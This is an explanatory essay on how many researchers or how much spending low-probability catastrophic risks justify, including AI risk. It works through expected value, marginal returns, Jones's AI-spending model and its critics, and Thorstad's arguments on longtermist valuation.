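# How many researchers a low-probability catastrophic risk should receive

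## What the question asks and what an answer needs

A catastrophic risk is the chance, over a stated period, of an event that kills a large part of humanity. Such events include a large asteroid impact, an engineered pandemic and, according to many researchers, a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People in government offices, universities, companies and charities work to prevent all of these, and governments and funders decide, often implicitly, how many people work on each. Whether they decide well depends on what a lower risk is worth, how much an extra person can lower it, and what that person would have done instead.

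Current staffing varies widely from one risk to another. In May 2025 one full-time civil servant oversaw the office that runs the United States' defence against asteroids, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). A count later that year found about 1,100 people at organisations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

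Critics have called both figures too low. The Inspector General's office judged the asteroid office's management structure and resources inadequate, because its duties had grown since 2014 and a single full-time official still ran it. For AI, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people who work on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that companies' spending on them looks tiny beside their spending on more powerful systems. The first complaint compares staff with duties, and the second compares staff with the budget for other work. Both may well be right, but these comparisons are not enough to establish it, because an office can be short-handed for duties that are not worth funding, and a small share of a vast budget can still be more than enough. A workforce is too small if one more person would do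 more good working on the risk than doing something else, and too large if the last person to join would have done more good elsewhere.

### Probability, harm and expected value

Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, a survey of the philosophy of the subject, treats a risk as a pair: a probability above zero, and an outcome that the decision-maker considers worse than the status quo. The usual way to compare such pairs is by expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

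EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of one death, the same as one certain death. Someone who counts every death equally and ranks options by expected value alone has no preference between the two. Many people do prefer one of them, and economists who follow a 1980 definition by Ralph Keeney call the gamble more catastrophic because it concentrates the same expected loss in one event.

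A probability should also be given with the period it covers. If a risk stays at 0.1% a year, the chance that the event happens at least once in t years is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which is about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. A reader who sees "1%" with no period and mistakes a figure for a century for a figure for a year will overstate the annual risk about a hundredfold.

Some probabilities are also much better known than others. As Stefánsson notes, astronomers can calculate with good confidence the chance that an asteroid will strike the Earth, whereas nobody has precise probabilities for the risks from AI or from deliberate changes to the climate. If we multiply a guessed probability by the size of the harm, the result is also a guess, however precisely it is stated.

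The harm is also hard to estimate. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, separates events that kill hundreds of millions of people from events that cause human extinction. A risk is existential when the event would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Beckstead thinks that, with the possible exception of AI, the lesser catastrophe is far more probable than extinction for every risk he knows of. He also thinks civilisation might not fully recover from it. There is little historical evidence on recovery, because the worst catastrophe since modern scientific and economic progress began, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed an estimated 3–5% of the world's population. Two analysts can therefore agree on the probability of a terrible pandemic but differ by many orders of magnitude on how much is at stake, because one counts only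 the deaths and the other also counts a future that might be lost.

The mitigable risk is the most that any amount of work could reduce a risk's probability. If a risk stands at 1% over the coming decade, and the best conceivable programme would still leave it at 0.7%, the mitigable risk is 0.3 percentage points. A risk that nobody could reduce would justify no researchers on prevention, whatever its probability, though it might justify a few to check that it really cannot be reduced.

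### What one more person adds

Two further terms are tractability, which is how much of a risk a given proportional increase in work removes, and neglectedness, which is how little work the risk already receives. Suppose that asteroids and pandemics each carry an expected toll of 10 million deaths over the next decade, and that a 10% larger workforce would remove 0.1% of either risk, or 10,000 expected deaths. The two risks are then equally tractable. But if 100 people work on asteroids and 1,000 on pandemics, a 10% increase takes 10 more people on asteroids and 100 more on pandemics. Each newcomer therefore prevents 1,000 expected deaths by working on asteroids, compared with 100 by working on pandemics.

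The returns curve shows how much the risk falls as the number of researchers grows. The marginal researcher is the next person to join, and that person's value is the amount they add to the total. This can be far from the field's average. If 50 researchers together prevent 5,000 expected deaths, the average is 100 each. If a fifty-first would raise the total to 5,020, the benefit of hiring that person is 20 expected deaths prevented. A field's past achievements are evidence about the average, and if the easiest work was done first, they will overstate what the next researcher would add.

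Sometimes the error runs the other way, because a field lacks one kind of person and everyone else has to wait. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within a few years, but that most of the money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He added that when a strong candidate declines, the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one. This matters because a candidate who could be replaced by a nearly equal runner-up adds only the difference between the two. However, Muehlhauser was recruiting at the time, and several readers who replied to him doubted that suitable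 applicants were so scarce.

Researchers who choose freely will not necessarily arrive at the right number either, because what they gain by joining a field differs from what they add to it. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model scientists who can stay with their usual work or enter a race in which the first to solve a problem takes the whole prize. In their example, three scholars could try to decode a newly discovered sequence of symbols. The prize is worth 20, and each entrant spends 4 to begin. Entrants also forgo other work worth 5 in total, however many enter, because a larger group finishes sooner. Alice, the strongest, enters, and so does Bob, whose expected gain is 1. Carol stays out because her expected winnings would not make up for what she would spend and forgo.

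Bob's decision makes sense for him, but in the model it lowers the combined gain from 11 with Alice alone (20 − 5 − 4) to 7, because he adds a second entry fee and no second prize. He also cuts the expected time to a solution by a third. That may not be worth 4 for an ancient inscription, but it could be worth vastly more for a vaccine in a year when a pandemic might start. The individual prize would reflect that value only by luck. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that self-interested choices can spread researchers efficiently but don't necessarily do so.

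### When to stop hiring

The pieces fit together in a short chain. Probability times harm gives the value at stake. The returns curve gives the part of it that one more researcher would save. Hiring should stop where that gain has fallen to the value of the person's next best work. If H is the harm, R(N) the amount by which N researchers lower the probability, and W the value of the next best work, the stopping point is the N at which

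H × [R(N + 1) − R(N)] = W

with R(N) never larger than the mitigable risk.

Suppose an event has a 1% probability of killing a billion people over the next ten years, for an expected toll of 10 million deaths. Suppose also that one more researcher, working for the whole decade, would lower the probability by one in ten million, from 1% to 0.99999%. Nobody could detect that change, but it would prevent 100 expected deaths. If the same person would otherwise spend the decade on hospital safety and prevent 40 deaths, they would do more good by working on the catastrophic risk. Hiring should continue until the next researcher would lower the probability by only four in a hundred million, which also amounts to 40 expected deaths. At that point the field has enough researchers, even though the catastrophe may be almost as probable as before, so a large remaining risk doesn't prove that more researchers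 are needed.

The probability affects the stopping condition only through R, because a larger risk usually leaves more to remove. If the researcher in the example removes a fixed fraction of the risk (one part in 100,000), a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% cuts the expected deaths averted from 100 to 10, and the researcher should stay in hospital safety. If the researcher removes the same absolute amount of risk in both cases, the lower probability makes no difference. So we can't determine the number of researchers from the probability without also estimating the returns curve.

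The rule dates to at least 1879, when the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a version of it. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) gives its result in modern terms: research yields the greatest total benefit when the marginal utility of effort is the same on every problem. In *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce described a procedure in which researchers begin with the most rewarding study, continue until it is no more rewarding than starting another, and then advance both together. He also explained that any inquiry reaches a stopping point because, as information grows fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while the resources needed to obtain it rise faster and faster.

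Philanthropic funders now apply the same rule to money. The charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it sets its threshold at a level where it expects to fund every opportunity it finds that exceeds it. As its funds grew, it lowered the threshold from eight times its benchmark to six. Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it had halved its own threshold for global health and wellbeing, so a health grant now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. Just as these thresholds depend on how much money is available, a threshold for assigning researchers would depend on how many researchers are available, so the right number to work on a risk can change even if the risk stays the same.

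Anyone applying the rule will probably have to rely on rough estimates. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell have each estimated the value of the same sets of grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that their estimates differed roughly threefold for a recent sample of Coefficient Giving's own grants, a large share of which were for policy work and research. If experienced analysts who share most of their methods differ this much about global health, estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened are unlikely to agree more closely.

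### The limits of headcount

The chain counts people, but a headcount does not distinguish part-time from full-time work. The usual correction is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time employees make one FTE. This adjusts for hours but does not account for larger differences between people.

Work on a risk can require equipment as well as researchers. NASA's asteroid office had a budget of $135.5 million and spent it largely on telescopes, orbit calculations and space missions that other people operate, so its own staff are a small part of the workforce it pays for. In a field that depends on instruments, a new telescope may be more useful than another researcher.

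How a field is defined can change a count of its researchers as much as hiring does. The figure of 1,100 covers organisations that one compiler could identify as working on AI safety. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought the figure undercounted staff at AI companies and missed academics whose research bears on safety. Some of the listed organisations also do unrelated work, which inflates the figure.

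FTEs are also not interchangeable, and a headcount doesn't show whether beginners have a good supervisor. Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation often hires people straight from university, who contribute quickly, but that it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

Money is no better as a substitute measure, because the same amount does not always add the same number of researchers. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Some of that money pays for computing power, and some for higher salaries, which may attract better researchers without adding more. The funder also said that its own staff time was the main limit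 on its impact, and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Under those conditions, doubling a budget may add few researchers that year.

### Where the main objections apply

Critics dispute each step of this reasoning. Some object to simply multiplying probability by harm, because a large enough disaster would then outweigh any ordinary good, however small its probability. Others doubt the returns curve, because nobody has measured how much an additional researcher lowers the probability of an unprecedented event, and some research may raise it. A third group points to crowding out, the loss of other useful work when people, money or attention move to a new field. They argue that the people best able to reduce a catastrophic risk may already be doing something worth more.

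## From the size of a risk to a justified budget

The stopping rule weighs lives saved in one job against lives saved in another. But a finance ministry usually has to weigh a request for money against a promised slight reduction in the chance of disaster, so it needs a price for small reductions in the risk of death. Governments already have such a price, and several writers have used it to argue that rich countries should spend far more on catastrophic risks, even without giving any weight to people not yet born.

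### The price of a small reduction in risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This is a price for small changes in risk, not for any particular person's life.

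Economists find out what people would pay by asking them, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. These figures come from small, familiar risks, often around one in 10,000 a year. Applying them to an event that would kill most of humanity is an extrapolation.

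### A package for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

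They then describe a package of measures the US government could fund: prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. The items they price total about $320 billion over the decade, and they allow $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

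That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest of the official values. If all the costs fall now and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. Both discounted sums exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than 5 times the costs. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

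The prices and discount rates here are conventional, and several are deliberately cautious, but the effect of the package is much less certain. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that, across a huge set of possible worlds that fit our present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That is a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. But 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the risk they assume for the decade, and 0.5 points is more than a quarter of it. If the risk were ten times smaller, the package would have to remove over half of it to achieve even a 0.1-point reduction.

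Their case is stronger for ordinary pandemics. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package cost. Pandemics this damaging have occurred about once a century, so the calculation doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, though it still depends on the measures removing a fifth of the risk.

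Even so, the total is little help in deciding how many researchers to employ, because about $122 billion of it would go to the pathogen-monitoring network and only about $10 billion to AI safety and governance. A package can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole when some of its parts would fail on their own.

Longtermists, who care especially about humanity's distant future, often argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to the enormous number of people who might otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley conclude from the figures that a government can act without accepting this argument if the interests of people alive today already justify much more spending.

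### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley test whether one package is worth its cost, while the Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to find the best amount to spend. He starts from the same value of $10 million per life, which implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during COVID-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

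In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending x on lowering the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending could remove, so φδ₀ is the mitigable risk. N people each spend x, and α measures how effective the money is. With unlimited spending, the risk falls to (1 − φ)δ₀. Each further billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk, so each billion removes less risk than the one before.

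The person chooses x to make u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV as large as possible, where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. This is the same as the stopping rule for hiring, except that consumption replaces the next best work.

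For his baseline Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of it mitigable, and a period of ten years. He sets the value of remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. For the effect of spending, he assumes that one full year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk, which, as Jones noted in slides from August 2025, means that a whole year of national output would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. On these values he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He then varies the assumptions one at a time:

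| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is mitigable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

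The best budget is smaller than the baseline when spending does little to reduce the risk, because there is less risk reduction to buy. It is also smaller when spending is very effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, the mitigable share from between 0% and 100%, the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other uncertain quantities from similarly wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so fewer than one run in fifty gave a positive share below 1%. The average is a poor guide because it combines many runs in which the best budget is very large with many in which it is zero. The percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are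 not the odds that a given budget is correct. When he raised the upper limit for the initial risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

### When the best budget is zero

Jones gives a short condition for spending nothing. It holds, approximately, when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the mitigable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the length of the period in years, and WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all of the mitigable risk, measured in years of GDP. A life that resumes ten years from now is worth about 120 years of income after discounting. Multiplying by a 1% risk and by the mitigable half gives a WTP of 0.6. At baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile.

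Now suppose that the initial risk is 0.1%, with everything else unchanged. The WTP falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the first dollar is not worth spending. On Jones's curve, each later dollar removes less risk than the first, so the best budget is zero.

A risk of 0.1% may still deserve some researchers. Suppose a team of 100 cost $500 million over a decade and lowered such a risk from 0.1% to 0.0999%. In a population of 340 million, that would prevent 340 expected deaths, worth $3.4 billion at the usual value of $10 million per life. On Jones's curve, the same spending would prevent about two. His calibration doesn't allow for a small group finding something cheap and useful early on, so its recommendation of zero results as much from the assumed returns as from the low probability.

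The T in the condition also appears to be a problem, because it counts ten years of effect against one year of cost. Spending 1% of GDP in each of ten years does ten times as much as spending it in one year, but it also costs ten times as much. If effect and cost cover the same period, T drops out and the baseline product is 0.3 instead of 3. Under Jones's other assumptions, even a 1% risk would then justify no spending.

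A calculation in dollars supports the same conclusion. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. At baseline, spending that much reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would use more than one and a half years' output, but Jones himself values removing the entire mitigable risk at only 0.6 of a year's output.

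The 15.8% and the 8.1% are therefore probably far too high given their premises. If T is removed and the rest of the baseline is kept, spending would become worthwhile at a risk of roughly 3%, or lower if money were several times more effective than Jones assumes. Some surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates above 3%, so a large budget for reducing AI risk could still be justified. But it would depend heavily on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending, which are the two hardest numbers to estimate.

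Jones's recommendations in his talks are more modest than his baseline. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion. He also calls the simple calculation of $100,000 per person incomplete because it leaves out how well the spending works.

### From dollars to researchers

The United States has 340 million people and produces $86,000 per person, so its GDP is about $29 trillion, and 1% of that is about $290 billion. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford, put the figure above $310 billion because the economy had grown by January 2026. Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, management and premises. The $290 billion would then employ 580,000 people. Jones's lower figure of $100 billion would employ 200,000, and his baseline of 15.8% of GDP would employ more than 9 million. The count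 of AI safety staff in late 2025 was about 1,100.

The benefit could justify paying for at most 580,000 researchers, and only under assumptions that make it worth 1% of GDP. Suppose that 2,000 researchers could remove all of the mitigable risk at a cost of $1 billion a year. Society might be willing to pay hundreds of times more for the same result, but hiring more researchers would not reduce the risk any further.

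The cost need not be salaries, either. The 4% of GDP in Jones's comparison with COVID-19 was mostly shopping, travel and work that people gave up. The economist Joshua Gans says in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI at present is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, which he does not expect because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right about the method, the main cost of safety would be lost income, and a country could bear a very large cost while employing few extra researchers.

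A government also could not hire 580,000 qualified people at a fixed price. Most of them have not been trained, and a rush to recruit those who have would raise salaries before it raised output. Another problem is that Jones's curve assumes spending never makes matters worse. The forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* puts the shortfall in AI safety funding at more than a thousandfold. In the comments, one reader asked how much risk each dollar was supposed to remove, and observed that many people who work on the risk from AI accuse one another of increasing it. A forum comment is weak evidence that their work has this effect, but it is a fair reminder that the curve assumes the possibility away.

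### What the economists dispute

In a conference discussion of the model, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised it as bold and transparent but questioned nearly every input. He noted that deaths in the pandemic were plainly attributable to the disease and the costs of the response were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what an investment in reducing it would consist of. This uncertainty is central to any attempt to convert the result into a number of researchers, because x in the model is simply money and α is whatever that money achieves.

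Lashkari's second concern was the probability. Jones supports his range partly with a survey of AI researchers, and Lashkari listed several biases that can distort such answers. People tend to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle, judge vivid dangers to be more likely, be overconfident, and answer differently when the wording changes. He also quoted critics who think the survey's questions reflect the outlook of people already worried about extinction. The first bias is especially important for small risks. If respondents report a true 0.1% risk as 1%, they move the estimate from Jones's zero to his 15.8%.

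Lashkari also doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Jones's earlier model has society choose how intensively to use AI, while the later one has it choose how much to spend on safety as AI advances regardless. Most proposed measures would affect both. Lashkari put all investment in AI at about 1% of American GDP, so the baseline would have the country spend about sixteen times as much on AI safety as on AI itself. It would be strange to plan for that without first considering whether to build less AI.

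Finally, the model uses a single probability, but some people are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike gambles with unknown odds. One formal version of this attitude is to choose the action that does best under the least favourable probabilities in a plausible range. This rule leads to a larger budget if the worst case is a high risk that research can reduce, but to no spending if the worst case is a risk that research cannot affect. Lashkari added that people will learn about the danger as the technology develops, whereas in the model they decide once. A government that expects to learn more might start with a moderate programme, train people who could expand it, and wait before committing several percent of GDP.

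Judith Chevalier, another economist, agreed with Jones that society should invest much more, but questioned whether governments value avoiding extinction in the way he assumes. In her published comment, *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she compared the value he puts on a life with what the United States has paid for defence against asteroids. She put the total at a generous $3 billion and guessed that the work had halved the danger, lowering the chance that an impact wipes out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved at roughly $750,000 each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million for a life ten years from now.

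The tenfold gap is evidence about what governments do, but it doesn't show that the higher price is wrong. Chevalier's calculation assumes constant returns, meaning that the last dollar bought as much safety as the first. If the early work was the most productive, the last dollar bought less, and the implied value of a life is higher. She acknowledges this but thinks spending is still low by the official standard. It may be low because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because voters find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very improbable event.

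She also points to free-riding. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone but pays the cost itself, so other countries have a reason to wait. Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic has the same problem, since it counts only American lives. In their example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the global risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, at least on their cautious assumptions, but worth buying for a group of countries that shared the bill. The justified number of researchers therefore depends on which countries are paying.

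Jones has since conceded that he cannot give an exact figure. He told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and said the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because the others will race anyway. That dilemma is a reason for a tax or an international agreement, and he has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. But the dilemma doesn't show what the research would achieve, which was Lashkari's question.

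### Adding future generations

The benefits counted so far go mainly to people alive today. Jones adds future people by raising V, the value at stake. He assumes that their effective number equals the present population and that each of their lives is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples V and raises the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the proportion of runs with a zero budget falls from 33.1% to 15.0%. The correction for T would lower these shares too, but with V tripled, a risk one-third as large can still justify the same first dollar of spending.

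Longtermists usually use far larger numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which allows for 10¹⁶ more lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. If that were the right way to count, it would be worth hiring almost any researcher who lowered the risk even slightly.

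David Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that people who hold this view often also believe that existential risk is very high, and that the second belief undermines the first. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model in which each century of human existence has value v and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

This is worth only four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

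Suppose that each century is worth v and carries the same risk r, and that researchers remove a fraction f of this century's risk without changing later risks. They raise the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected future after it, so the benefit is f × v. This doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk gives researchers more to remove but shortens the expected future. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human life. If researchers instead remove a fixed amount of risk, say one percentage point, the benefit is 0.5v when the risk is 2% a century and only 0.05v when it is 20%.

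More optimistic assumptions about the future help less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.5v when it is 20%. Even cutting every century's risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of v when the risk is 20%.

In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applied this reasoning to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would remove 1% of the risk of biological extinction, and assumed humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. Thorstad first added the other existential risks, since preventing a pandemic does little for the distant future if something else is likely to end humanity first. He then limited the programme's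 effect to the present century. The table shows the resulting cost per year of life saved, for three estimates of how often such a catastrophe would occur.

| Biological extinctions expected per century | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 20%, effect in this century only | Total risk of 1%, effect in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
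| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, and most of the corrected figures are well above it. But many government agencies will pay tens of thousands of dollars per year of life, and several of the corrected figures still meet that standard. A health ministry could therefore be justified in hiring a biosecurity researcher even if a charity with cheaper ways to save lives would not be.

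Thorstad makes two further objections to Bostrom's arithmetic. First, humanity has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk stays below about two in a million every century, and people alive today can't control the risk ten thousand centuries from now. Second, the future population may be much smaller than Bostrom supposes. Thorstad cites one projection, based on falling birth rates, in which only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born.

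The main answer to Thorstad is that the risk need not stay high. He discusses this possibility himself, calling it the time of perils. On this view, the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He thinks the evidence for it is weak. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that one needn't be confident in it, and puts the chance of lasting safety at 5% or 10%. Some dangers, such as asteroids, recur every year, while others come with a transition that humanity either survives or does not. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger of the second kind, and a benign system might then suppress other threats.

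A small chance that the risk will fall sharply after this century can greatly increase the value of reducing it now. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, and there is a 10% chance it will fall to 0.1% for every century afterwards. If it falls, surviving this century is worth 1,000v, and removing a fraction f of the present risk is worth 200 × f × v. Averaged with the 90% chance that the risk stays at 20%, the expected benefit is about 21 times Thorstad's f × v. A comment on a related model, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, makes the general point that a low but not tiny probability of low long-run risk can produce huge expected values.

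When a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the reply's author said it was a subjective judgement. In the example above, the benefit is about twice f × v if the chance of lasting safety is 0.5%, and about a hundred times f × v if it is 50%. Thorstad's critics are right that he should not treat a constant risk as certain, but under their alternative the value of a researcher can vary fiftyfold depending on a guess. If the chance of lasting safety were one in a billion, they would also have to answer the charge of fanaticism, which they avoid by relying on 5% or 10%.

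The value of the work also depends on how long its benefit lasts. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends Thorstad's model so that risk can change from year to year and a reduction can last for any length of time. A law that limits the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, whereas a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. Two researchers who remove the same amount of risk this year can therefore contribute very different amounts if only one of them produces something that later generations can keep using.

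Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should leave most of the value of future generations out of their budgets, because counting all of it would justify too much. If losing those generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley argue that rejecting it would reduce safety only a little, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports the most effective measures and further measures would reduce risk by less.

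Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

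In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make an exception to the ordinary cost-benefit test for refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Such refuges fail the test because they would save hardly anyone alive now. But if Americans cared enough about the distant future to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

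## How much each additional researcher reduces a risk

For most catastrophic risks, nobody has measured the returns curve, and Jones assumed an exponential one. Another approach is to start from how little we know about the problem's difficulty and work out how much we should expect additional effort to help.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple model of a problem that people need to solve only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor. The problem has a difficulty D, which means that it is solved after D units of work and that any less achieves nothing. But we may not know D even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, he suggests treating a problem's difficulty as unknown in this way if we would not give any tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing D.

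Someone this uncertain could treat every tenfold range as equally likely, between the least work x that might be enough and the most work y that might be necessary. The chance that z units of work will solve the problem is then

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling the work adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the chance of success. This gain doesn't depend on z, so it is the same for every doubling between x and y, which is the definition of logarithmic returns.

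Suppose a problem might take anything from one to 10,000 researchers, each working for a decade, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges in between. Ten researchers then have a 25% chance of solving it, and 20 have a 32.5% chance. A thousand have a 75% chance, and 2,000 have an 82.5% chance. Both doublings add 7.5 percentage points, but the first takes ten more people and the second takes a thousand more. The eleventh researcher adds about one percentage point, and the 1,001st adds about a hundredth of a point.

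The chances above apply before anyone starts. If z units of work have already failed, the easy possibilities are gone, and the chance that one more unit will succeed is 1/(z × ln(y/z)). In the example, the next researcher has a 1.4% chance of solving the problem after ten have failed and a 0.043% chance after a thousand have failed, a difference of a factor of 33 instead of 100.

The z in these formulas is accumulated work, and today's headcount can be a poor measure of it. If 100 people have worked on one problem for 50 years and another 100 have just started on a second, a newcomer adds proportionally far less to the work on the first.

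### From one problem to a whole field

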